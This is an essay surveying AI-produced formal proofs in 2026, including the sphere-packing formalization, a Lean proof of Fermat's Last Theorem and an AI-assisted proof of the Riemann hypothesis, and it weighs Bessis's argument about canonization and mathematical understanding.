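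*Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes two worries about Math Inc.'s formal proof of Viazovska's theorem. One was that the company would present it as a success for AI alone, though it rested on almost two years of work by people at the start of their careers. The bigger worry was that the company would declare the project finished. Nobody had ever doubted the theorem, so the formalization by itself was "close to worthless". The participants wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library for later work. Avigad uses a colleague's phrase, "drive-by proving", for what the company had done.

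Hariharan told Scientific American that his team had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the formalization. Patrick Massot, an expert in formalized mathematics, was much angrier. He predicted that AI companies would turn the field into a "giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less shiny projects. Baez (2026) passed on this warning in *AI and formalization* and added that influential mathematicians should keep stressing the importance of understanding.

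Math Inc. has a reasonable defence on several points. Auguste Poiroux, who works there, told Scientific American that the company had not meant to keep its progress secret but "didn't fully consider the consequences" in the excitement. The company shared the credit and promised to help clean up the code. In its announcement, it also conceded Bessis's main point, that organizing and maintaining formal proofs is harder and more consequential than getting them to compile. Poiroux is also a co-author of the paper by Hariharan and colleagues, and the team had invited AI companies to help.

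Math Inc. could have avoided the complaint about secrecy by keeping in touch, but not the complaint about incentives. Bessis argues that the company took the reward for the first formalization at this level and left none for the people cleaning up after it.

### What a library needs

The difference between a one-off lemma and a library lemma shows up in very simple mathematics. Here are two facts about even numbers in Lean:

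```
theorem six_plus_ten : Even (6 + 10) := by decide

theorem sum_of_evens {m n : ℕ} (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, rfl⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, rfl⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by ring⟩
```

The lemma `six_plus_ten` states that 6 + 10 is even, and the computer proves it by calculation. The lemma `sum_of_evens` states that the sum of any two even numbers m and n is even. Its proof writes m as a + a and n as b + b, so that the sum is (a + b) + (a + b). A later proof that requires 8 + 14 to be even can use `sum_of_evens` but not `six_plus_ten`.

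A library also needs an interface, which programmers call an API. For even numbers, the interface is a collection of ready-made facts, such as that an even number times any whole number is even. Someone who has these facts rarely needs to go back to the definition. In *Discussion for Autoformalization*, a thread that Hariharan opened in 2026, Chris Birkbeck of the sphere-packing team had an AI tool list the new definitions in Gauss's code. It found 161, mostly basic, and from what he could see they generally had no interface. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London replied that such definitions can make life worse, because the only way to prove anything about them is to unpack them.

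Birkbeck did find one definition with a small interface, called `cuspWidth`. It comes from the theory of modular forms and measures how far one has to move before such a function's pattern repeats. Gauss had defined it only for certain groups of matrices with whole-number entries. Mathlib already had a definition that also works for matrices with real entries, so Birkbeck called Gauss's "a worse version".

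In Lean, a matrix of whole numbers and the same matrix with its entries treated as real numbers are different kinds of object, so a proof has to include a conversion each time it passes from one to the other. In *Formalizing modular forms*, Loeffler (2026) complains of expressions that begin with four conversion arrows in a row, and recommends more general definitions partly because they avoid this.

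Libraries also keep changing. Between January and November 2026, the sphere-packing project moved from version 4.27 of Lean to a preliminary release of 4.37, and each upgrade could break old proofs. Someone then has to repair them, which is harder if a single proof runs to hundreds of lines. But good formal code can be easy to revise. De Moura, the creator of Lean, quotes Terence Tao on a project whose main theorem contained the number 12. When a new paper improved it to 11, Tao's team changed the number in the theorem, and 90 per cent of the thousands of lines in its proof still worked.

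Birkbeck joked that an AI system may not mind unpacking definitions all the time, in which case interfaces would be a convenience for slow human readers. Bessis's essay replies to this sort of objection that even superhuman mathematics would need canonization, for reasons of complexity. He doesn't spell out the argument, but a calculation makes it plausible. Suppose 20 layers of definitions are built on a basic one, and each layer uses the one below it twice. Unpacking the top definition completely gives 2²⁰ copies of the basic one, which is more than a million. A faster computer can handle a few more layers, but each layer doubles the work. So machines also benefit from facts they can use without unpacking everything, though these need not be the facts that people find natural.

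### What became of the code

Gauss took the dimension 8 project from about 20,000 lines of code to 80,000, and a clean-up pass then reduced it to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues report that producing the proof was easier than cleaning it up. Gauss had repeated the same patterns of reasoning where a person would have written one lemma. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, and it had also proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. In spring 2026 the team was still working out how closely the code follows the intended proof.

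Gauss had also proved a general theorem about modular forms, which the team had included in the blueprint but did not need for the sphere-packing result. Mathlib could use a theorem like this. Math Inc. lost it when compressing the code, then restored it the same day after Birkbeck mentioned it. Shortening a proof is therefore different from canonizing it, because trying only to prove one theorem in as few lines as possible may remove the most reusable part first. In April, Loeffler, who had developed some of the theory the project relied on, judged the quality of the shortened code "not brilliant (but not terrible either)".

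At the end of February, the project's main version still had `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where the proof of the main theorem should be. Gauss's proof was in a separate proposal. According to Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, the team released an updated version on 25 November. Its compiled files took up 19 megabytes, down from 24 in January. The project therefore doesn't seem to have absorbed tens of thousands of extra lines unchanged, although changes in Lean could account for some of the difference. People were still working on the project nine months after Math Inc. had taken the prize, so Massot's prediction that nothing would live there again was too bleak in this case.

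Mathlib accepts code that people have written with AI, and some of its contributors name the AI system as a co-author. Review is the bottleneck. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* describes a queue of proposed changes that is growing partly because of AI tools, and a limited number of maintainers with time to read them. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a separate library for results that are "merely true", which could accept AI-written proofs without the review that Mathlib requires. Their proposal is close to Bessis's two layers, but it treats the second layer as worth organizing, since people could use its theorems while deciding which proofs deserve the effort of canonization.

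### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

A much larger test came in September 2026, when Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives its size as 13 million lines, with 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib. Claude wrote the proof in eleven days in August, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof.

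Buzzard had been leading a project to formalize the same theorem since 2024. A year before Claude's proof, someone asked him in the discussion of Gauss whether he would mind if Math Inc. formalized it first. He answered that he "would be elated", but doubted how well such systems would handle definitions. When Anthropic sent him the proof, he called it an extraordinary achievement. Anthropic quotes him as saying that AI-written formal proofs are "now robust enough to be built upon". But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also said the result tells us nothing about mathematics.

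These remarks are compatible. Mathematicians had known since 1995 that the theorem was true, and Claude's proof followed a known route. Buzzard learned that AI systems can build thousands of formal results on one another without the whole failing. He still has plenty to do, because he promised his funder contributions to the shared library as well as a proof.

Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. One reason is that Claude proved several of the deep theorems only in the special cases needed for Fermat. Barry Mazur's theorem, for example, restricts the symmetries of certain curves, but Claude only needed a version for the curve that a counterexample to Fermat would produce. That version doesn't apply to other curves, so a mathematician who needs Mazur's theorem for one of them is in much the same position as someone who has `six_plus_ten` and needs 8 + 14.

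Even so, the proof is a problem for any strict version of Bessis's claim. No person has read all 13 million lines, yet dozens of Claude agents used one another's theorems to prove harder ones. So a proof can be reusable, at least by machines, before anybody understands it as a whole. The agents' method is more favourable to Bessis, because machines, too, did better when the correct code was organized into a library. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on a platform called Prove2Me, which mapped which theorems depended on which and described each one in ordinary language so that agents could search for it.

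### Long proofs before AI

Bessis admits that unintelligible proofs existed before AI, and mentions the four-colour theorem, the classification of finite simple groups and the Kepler conjecture. He doesn't discuss them in detail, but they are good test cases because mathematicians have had decades to find out what such proofs are useful for.

Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem by supposing that some map needs five colours and considering the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of neighbouring countries and showed that every map contains at least one of them. A computer then confirmed that none could occur in a smallest map needing five colours, so there is no such map. People can understand this strategy without looking at the cases, and they have used its techniques in other colouring problems. Four mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements in the 1990s,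 but they still needed a computer to check them.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a language similar to Lean. The tools he developed for it later helped a team formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, a long and difficult result about groups. So the four-colour proof did add to mathematics, through the parts that people had designed rather than the computer's list of checked cases.

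Finite simple groups play roughly the same role for groups of symmetries as primes do for whole numbers. Their classification puts each of them in one of 18 infinite families or on a list of 26 exceptions. About a hundred authors wrote the proof, which runs to roughly 10,000 pages. Specialists could read each part, but hardly anyone could claim to have mastered the whole. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, although one large part had a gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled only in 2004. Others had meanwhile been using the theorem constantly, because it lets them show that something holds for all finite simple groups by going through the families and exceptions.

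The classification is therefore an extremely useful theorem with a barely readable proof. It also shows that mathematicians will sometimes tidy up a proof after the credit for the theorem has been claimed. Since 1994, Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons, Ronald Solomon and later colleagues have been publishing a more orderly proof in a series of books. This canonization by hand is evidence against the view that the honor code makes such work impossible. But it has taken a few specialists more than thirty years, so it is a poor model for handling a new batch of AI proofs every month.

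Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of equal balls in three dimensions, was the one most in doubt. Hales completed it in 1998 with 250 pages of argument and about three gigabytes of computer data. After years of work, the referees were only 99 per cent certain that it was correct. Hales therefore started a project to formalize it, which finished in August 2014.

The formalization of Hales's proof settled a real question, unlike that of Viazovska's theorem, so nobody could have called it close to worthless. But Hales's case-by-case analysis is specific to three dimensions, and Viazovska did not need it for dimension 8. Her much shorter proof helped to solve another case within days. Formal checking is most valuable when people doubt a proof, but it can't make the proof more useful for solving other problems.

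Bessis concedes that some theorems may have no conceptual proof. A weaker claim follows from logic, which is that some theorems must have only proofs too long for anyone to read. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it is provable. If a program could calculate from a statement's length how long its shortest proof could be, another program could decide whether the statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. So no program can calculate such a limit, and some short statements have only enormously long proofs. This doesn't tell us which theorems they are, and a long proof may still contain good ideas.

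There would be no disgrace in placing theorems like these in Mathslop. But nobody can tell from an unreadable first proof whether a readable one exists. A readable proof can take more than 350 years to find, as Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. If people stop looking once a machine has found a proof, they may never learn whether there is a readable one. That is a good reason to keep trying, as mathematicians are now doing with the Riemann hypothesis.

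### What a disposable proof can teach

The software engineer Kellan Elliott-McCrea agrees with much of the essay's argument but thinks Bessis undervalues throwaway work. In *Canonization and the Overhang*, he writes that programmers learn a lot from disposable code, because they often can't tell whether an idea is right or worth pursuing until users try it. Some of that code later becomes stable and general, but he also values the code that never does.

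Bessis anticipated the comparison with ordinary software, whose users soon complain if it doesn't satisfy them. Users don't run Lean code in that way. It sits in a library until somebody uses it to formalize another theorem, so its only user is "the future of mathematics", and there is nobody to report its faults today.

This is a good reason for high standards in Mathlib, but a rough proof can still teach mathematicians something. Before Gauss finished dimension 8, the sphere-packing team had been stuck on a step that involved integrating along a path that touches the edge of the region where the functions make sense. One of the first questions in the public discussion was how Gauss had dealt with this step. Hariharan and colleagues found in the code an argument based on a standard result called the Poincaré lemma, and they now want to extend the argument to other paths. Gauss's solution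 was useful to them because they had already struggled with the problem.

A complete rough proof also makes cleaning up safer. The team can replace one ugly lemma at a time, and Lean will immediately flag anything that depended on it and no longer works. Without a complete proof, they might spend months polishing definitions that turn out to be wrong for a later step.

Readers can also learn which argument a machine used. After Claude proved the part of Mazur's work it needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, a human reviewer remarked that it had not used the argument mathematicians usually cite. Claude went back over the proof, in reasoning that Anthropic reproduces, and concluded that the reviewer was right and that it had followed Mazur's 1977 paper, not the better-known one from 1978. Someone who knew both papers could learn something from this without reading millions of lines of Lean.

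David Renshaw, who helped check Gauss's code for the sphere-packing team, had enjoyed chess experts' commentaries on AlphaZero's games and hoped that the project's leaders would write a similar commentary on the proof. They would have only the finished proof to work from, because Math Inc. declined to release the history of how Gauss had arrived at it.

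## The Riemann hypothesis and other large AI proofs: forecast and outcome

In April, Bessis described a disaster for mathematics that he called "the nuclear scenario". In this scenario, within a year, an AI laboratory assembles a secret team, "throws a few billion dollars of compute at the Riemann hypothesis" and produces a Lean proof of 2,000,000 lines. He did not expect this exact scenario, but he expected that someone would soon claim that AI had "solved math", and that the public would take the evidence as a defeat for human intelligence.

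Seven months later, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Bessis thinks a proof nobody can read gives later mathematicians nothing to build on. Many people have tried to read this one, so it is the best test so far of whether such proofs stay unreadable.

### What the hypothesis asserts

Primes become rarer as numbers grow. There are 25 of them up to 100, or one number in four, and 78,498 up to a million, or about one in thirteen. The chance that a number near n is prime is roughly 1 divided by the natural logarithm of n. Adding up these chances for every number up to a million gives an estimate of about 78,627 primes, which is 129 too many. The Riemann hypothesis amounts to the claim that, apart from a slowly growing factor, the error in this estimate never exceeds the square root of the number you count up to. That square root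 is 1,000 for a million and 1,000,000 for a trillion.

Each zero of the zeta function in the critical strip adds a wave to the error, and the wave grows faster the farther across the strip the zero lies. If the count goes 10,000 times as far, the wave from a zero on the centre line becomes 100 times as large, while the wave from a zero three quarters of the way across would become 1,000 times as large. If all the zeros are on the centre line, no wave grows faster than the square root of the number the count goes up to.

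### The proof of 20 November

Levent Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note on his personal website, with a link to the Lean code. He had worked on it for about six weeks with an unreleased version of Claude, according to Entrevue's *Hypothèse de Riemann*. OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October, which says that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edges of the strip. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, he calls Alpöge's result "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

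The proof is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a simpler kind of arithmetic, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The method depends on repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, and a root repeated ten times counts as ten of them. So if every point being counted is a root repeated ten times, there are at most ten such points. A root is repeated when the polynomial's derivative is also zero there. For example, (x − 2)² and its derivative, 2(x − 2), are both zero at x = 2. But nobody can differentiate a whole number, so the method had no obvious equivalent for ordinary primes.

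Alpöge's substitute is a chain of theta lifts, as he explains in the note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A theta lift is a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another, and each link in the chain imitates one repetition of a root. Claude proposed using √X links for a weighted count of the primes up to X, which means 1,000 links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge chose this step, out of dozens that had amazed him, to astonish his colleagues.

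He guided the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler problem he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote. He based his account of Claude's parts on a machine-written summary and warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense", Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran it through several independent checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 modules of the code compile and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's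 *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

The checkers also had to make sure that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. This was easier because Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis and Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

The code also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help count primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7. The guarantee for Gary Miller's 1976 primality test depended on this version, so it no longer rests on an unproven assumption. Number theorists gained this and many similar benefits before anyone could explain the proof.

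### How close the scenario came

| | Bessis's scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Date | within a year of April 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| People | a secret team at an AI laboratory | one Anthropic mathematician working with Claude |
| Cost | a few billion dollars of computing | unknown outside Anthropic |
| Length in Lean | 2,000,000 lines | 17 million lines, then 76,000 |
| Human share | probably too small to call it a human proof | Alpöge guided the approach and Claude supplied key steps |

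Bessis came much closer to the date than most people who tried to predict it. About a month before the announcement, Terence Tao had suggested 2050. A week before, users of the forecasting site Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035. In September, Richard Schwartz, who set the Möbius-band problem for First Proof, published a short story in which the hypothesis is settled in June 2035 and the influencer who typed the final prompt admits to understanding nothing. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that professional forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. But Bessis gave no probability for his scenario, so he deserves credit more for taking the possibility seriously than for forecasting it successfully.

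Cost is the hardest part to compare, because Anthropic did not say at the time how much computing power the proof took, according to Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*. One mathematician worked on it for six weeks, but he may have had thousands of copies of Claude working for him, so his time may be only a small part of the cost.

Bessis was partly right about secrecy. Alpöge found the proof late on 15 November and messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking whether he could announce it. Anthropic was about to list its shares and had raised about 81 billion dollars, according to Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann*. Alpöge published the day after the shares began trading. He called the timing terrible and denied that it was deliberate. The company kept the result quiet for five days,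 but Alpöge describes a collaboration between himself and Claude, far from a secret team spending billions.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The length of the original proof was a poor guide to its difficulty. Alpöge had written that a version in ordinary language would fill more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. On 23 November he said it was a joke. He had not wanted to attach machine-written "slop" to such a problem and could not produce anything readable himself, so he had gone for length. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as writing, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles."

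Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by removing everything that the main theorems did not use. This would have saved at most about 8 per cent of the code, and the pruned version never compiled. They found that the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest built the tools for it, including much established mathematics that Mathlib lacked.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and other Anthropic employees published two new versions made with Claude. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* gives Sernau's brief explanation of the method. They unrolled the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then packed the result into definitions again. This let them combine steps from different modules, which pruning could not do because it leaves each module as it is. Some parts needed completely new arguments. For example, the new proof omits a section of the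 original connected with Vandiver's conjecture, an old question about number systems. Sernau said he could not reveal much more about the method.

The compact version has about 76,000 lines, excluding comments and blank lines. It relies on Mathlib and the same three standard axioms, and it has no gaps. An ordinary computer can build it in one or two hours, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. *Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it on 26 November and found no errors. The other version has about 300,000 lines and is written to be easier to read, with explanations and a guide.

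For comparison, the formal proof of Viazovska's theorem in eight dimensions still had 60,000 lines after its first clean-up. Line counts depend on how much of the necessary theory Mathlib already contains, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is fairly ordinary in size. It is less than 4% as long as the one Bessis imagined.

The new versions cast some doubt on Bessis's claim in April that the ability of leading models to canonize formal proofs "barely exceed[s] zero". Claude wrote all the Lean code and documentation in these versions, with direction and advice from Anthropic's staff. A version written to use as few lines as possible may be no better as library code than Gauss's. But the team also changed definitions and arguments, which is part of what Kontorovich means by canonization, and made a separate version for readers. Nobody has yet shown that either version meets Mathlib's standards.

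A user called jychang had also been making a compact version, using GPT-6.2 Sol on a 100-dollar ChatGPT subscription, and was about 70 per cent finished, with 35,000 lines, when Anthropic published first. Something similar had happened on a larger scale to the sphere-packing team.

### What number theorists have learned

When the compact version appeared, no mathematician had read all of it, and it had no accompanying paper. Rubinstein had separately begun to explain the proof, writing a first account of its ideas with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By 22 November the draft was 265 pages long, but several intermediate results still lacked a proof that people could easily follow.

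Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a later analysis in which Rubinstein explains the core of the argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the primes with elliptic curves that have complex multiplication, which means they have extra symmetries. For example, the equation y² = x³ − x still holds if x is replaced with −x and y with iy, because i² = −1. The argument also uses theta functions, so this part of Alpöge's sketch seems to have made sense after all.

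One of its central ideas is to constrain a number by using its divisibility and its size together. For example, the only non-negative whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 is 0. Number theorists often use this principle by constructing a quantity, showing that it is highly divisible, and separately proving a limit on its size. In the Riemann proof, combining the two constraints leads to the estimates that give the exponent 1/2, which is the square root in the hypothesis.

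There are also two much longer accounts, one of 1,687 pages from the rh-lean-roadmap project and one of 1,155 pages by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. AI did much of the writing, and nobody has independently reviewed either account in full. Both are still far shorter than the proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to some Dedekind zeta functions, which play the same role for other number systems as Riemann's function does for whole numbers. Its proof takes three theorems from the literature as additional axioms, and people still need to check that the formal versions of those theorems match the published ones.

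So far, most number theorists have talked about what they hope to learn. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thinks a proof people understood would complete a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Nestor Guillen of New York University told AFP that he expects the understanding to have many applications in the coming months and years, according to Boursorama's *Un mathématicien annonce la résolution d'un des plus célèbres problèmes du monde* (2026). Tao thinks digesting the proof will take time, but notes that in this case there is at least a human author to talk to.

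A smaller case gives some reason for optimism. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine found a more intuitive proof of Claude's August result on the zeros, then went further. In Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*, he compares Claude to the big machines that dig up a treasure at an archaeological site, and himself to the people who want to know how it got there.

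In March, Tao had said mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Rubinstein's analysis is right, Claude's proof may well contain such a connection, which other people had to find in 17 million lines of code. That would support Bessis's premise that hard theorems used to require new concepts, but it would make the proof a poor example of his next premise, that AI can prove such theorems without them.

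This proof has not stayed unintelligible in the way Bessis feared. Within two weeks, mathematicians had an outline of the argument, a shorter proof and the first attempts to extend it. But they were working on the most famous conjecture in their subject, the author was available for questions, and his company was paying for the clean-up. A proof of a less famous result would be unlikely to get any of this attention or support.

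### The replies Bessis expected

Bessis also listed what mathematicians would say after his imagined proof, and predicted that nobody would listen.

Bessis predicted that mathematicians would complain that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was unreadable, and that the public would shrug because most people find all mathematics unreadable. Mathematicians did complain. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, in a New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Eugenia Cheng denied that the proof was mathematics at all. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to a helicopter flying to the top of Everest, which is a great achievement in helicopter technology but has nothing to do with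 mountaineering.

Conrad's complaint was fair, and Alpöge said he felt guilty about giving no explanation. Cheng's comparison is less convincing, because a helicopter leaves no route for climbers, while a Lean proof contains every step. Rubinstein has been turning those steps into something people can follow. The newspapers also took more interest in the problem than Bessis expected. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* is largely about the difference between being convinced that a theorem is true and knowing why.

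In Bessis's scenario, mathematicians would also say that the people working with the machine had really proved the theorem, though he "would probably vote no". The humans have a stronger claim in the real case. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, and Sutherland called the proof a human triumph too, according to KultureGeek's *Claude résout l'hypothèse de Riemann*. Without Alpöge's sense of where to look, Claude might have spent six weeks on ideas that led nowhere, as it had in August. But Alpöge credits Claude with decisive steps that he could not yet explain. The timeline in his note also begins with OpenAI's announcement of a "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October, so another company's earlier work had helped. It seems fair to call this a joint proof, but that is of limited comfort to other mathematicians, because only people inside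 Anthropic could use the same version of Claude.

Few people seem to have objected that the proof cost too much, understandably, since nobody outside the company knows what it cost. Bessis had already seen the weakness of this objection. He asked what would happen if the conjecture turned out to be much easier and needed only "nominal resources". The comparison with university budgets would then work against mathematicians. The broadcaster and mathematician Hannah Fry drew this conclusion after the proof, asking how anyone could justify funding a university department if AI can advance knowledge faster and at lower cost.

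Bessis considered it "profound and valid" to reply that people had invented the question and all the concepts needed to state it. The Association for Human Mathematics, a new organization of mathematicians opposed to AI, made this point almost word for word. According to Revue21, it said the announcement relied on more than a century of human work but had not advanced mathematical understanding by a single day.

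The first half of that statement is true. Riemann asked the question, Stepanov supplied the model for the proof, and the code depends on a library that people curate. But this debt to earlier mathematicians does not show that anyone will need the next generation to supply concepts. The second half of the statement was reasonable at the time but looked doubtful once Rubinstein had written out his 15 steps. Bessis feared that this kind of reply would make mathematicians look like sore losers, and the association made that more likely by adding a claim that could go out of date within days.

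Bessis did not foresee that mathematicians would also produce a proof of their own. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil released a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for almost twelve years without AI. Masullo says the draft is not fit for submission. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, finds it credible and without major gaps, and says it takes a completely different approach. If the proof is correct, number theorists will be able to compare a human and a machine-assisted proof of the same theorem and see which one they learn more from.

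### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result resembles the nuclear scenario more closely than the Riemann proof does. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, under the equations, reach infinite speed in finite time. On 8 September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers showing that some related equations can break down in this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Hours later, OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem with such a force, which the official problem statement allows. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote out the full result in Lean.

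More than 10,000 AI agents had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. Bessis had heard in the spring that Google was making an enormous effort on it, but OpenAI solved it. Guillen considered the Riemann proof a happier event because a researcher had produced it with an AI assistant, whereas AI alone had produced the Navier–Stokes solution. Almost a month after OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians were still trying to establish whether the solution added anything to human understanding.

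On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force. Their paper has 79 pages, so people can at least read the argument, but it depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October. Infostart's *Mi történik a világgazdasággal, ha a tudományos felfedezés szinte ingyenessé válik?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model needed an average of three hours of machine time per result, which excludes the cost of developing the model. By the next day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and corrected fourteen, together about one in forty. Only about 42 per cent of the remaining 719 had formal proofs of their main results.

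Bessis's word "Mathslop" is too favourable for the other 58 per cent, because it implies that the results are known to be correct. More than 400 of these manuscripts had no formal proof, so mathematicians had to read them to check whether they were correct. The low rate of corrections is encouraging, but it reflects only the mistakes found within a day.

There are also far too many manuscripts for each to get the treatment the Riemann proof received. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a French Fields medallist, said on the radio the next day that the release had made him cry and that OpenAI had "annihilated" his research field.

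### Bessis's own reaction

On 18 November, two days before the proof, Bessis gave a talk about his essay at the École normale supérieure in Paris. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls rereading the nuclear scenario the evening before and realising that he now expected it to happen. He thought an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come as early as 2027 or 2028. He asked his followers on X when they expected one. Of the 763 who voted, 40 per cent said by the end of 2027 and another 24 per cent said by the end of 2031.

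He also discovered that his own essay contained a link to a post on X by Levent Alpöge. In April he had written of the "growing defiance" of younger mathematicians, many of whom were joining AI companies, and had linked that phrase to the post.

Bessis published his reaction on 23 November, before the shorter versions of the proof appeared. He said he felt as he had in April, when he wrote that he ought to be "vindicated and happy" but was also "puzzled, worried, and sad". He thought "something huge" was over, but not mathematics itself. He had decided not to discuss what he calls "the OpenAI dump" in the talk, since everyone in the room already knew about it. He addressed the twenty-year-olds in the audience and spoke mainly about what mathematics is and how it changes the people who do it. He regards the fall of the theorem economy as "both a first-order disaster and a near-miracle".

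## Whether AI can also explain, define and build theories

Bessis's last premise, that what is valuable in mathematics survives, would be in doubt if AI took over more than proving theorems. He thinks the more profound work is choosing problems, making conjectures, finding and simplifying concepts and, above all, building theories. But he writes that machines will one day "probably surpass humans on all aspects of mathematical creativity".

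Bessis can still rely on two claims: that in spring 2026 AI could barely do this work and current trends were not leading straight to machines that could, and that people would want to understand mathematics even if machines did all of it better. The first claim can go out of date, and Barak warns against depending on anything like it in *Math after AI*, writing that anyone who hopes or believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories is "bound to be disappointed".

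### What a new definition can do

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) gives a good example of a definition that mattered. The example concerns processes in which someone throws the same die forever. Two such processes count as the same if a code can translate the throws of one die into throws of the other and back, preserving the probabilities and the passage of time. In the 1950s, mathematicians could not tell most pairs of these processes apart.

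Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai found one by adapting entropy, a measure of disorder from physics. An outcome with probability 1/2 counts as 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 as 2 bits, and one with probability 1/8 as 3 bits. The entropy is the average number of bits per throw. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 and a fair four-sided die has an entropy of 2, so no code can turn one into the other. A five-sided die that shows one face half the time and each of the others an eighth of the time also has an entropy of 2, since 1/2 × 1 + 4 × 1/8 × 3 = 2. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that equal entropy is enough for a code to exist, so the throws of the four-sided die can be turned into those of the five-sided die and back.

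Gangloff thinks that mathematicians arrive at new concepts in several ways, and that skill at one probably doesn't carry over to the others. They can borrow from science, as Kolmogorov and Sinai did, or connect distant fields. They can also turn a human practice into a mathematical object, as Alan Turing did in 1936 when he based his definition of computation on a clerk following a rulebook. Or a problem can force them to find a new concept. By 1824, mathematicians knew that no general formula using roots and ordinary arithmetic solves every fifth-degree equation. But some of these equations can be solved that way, such as x⁵ = 2, while others can't, such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0. Évariste Galois explained the difference by studying the group of symmetries among an equation's solutions, an idea he could not have got from a list of solved equations.

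According to Gangloff, AI does best when someone has already specified what kind of thing to look for, such as a counterexample or a faster algorithm. A program can then generate and score candidates. Turing, by contrast, first had to decide that a clerk's routine could be defined mathematically.

### AI and definitions in 2026

A large test of how AI handles definitions took place in the weeks before Bessis published his essay. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) set about 30,000 AI agents to work on a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics, which uses algebra to count things. The agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.5, organised themselves much as programmers do. Some wrote statements in Lean, some proved them, and others reviewed the results or worked through a shared list of problems. In one week they wrote 130,000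 lines of Lean and completed all 340 theorems and definitions the researchers had chosen. The researchers put the cost at about $100,000.

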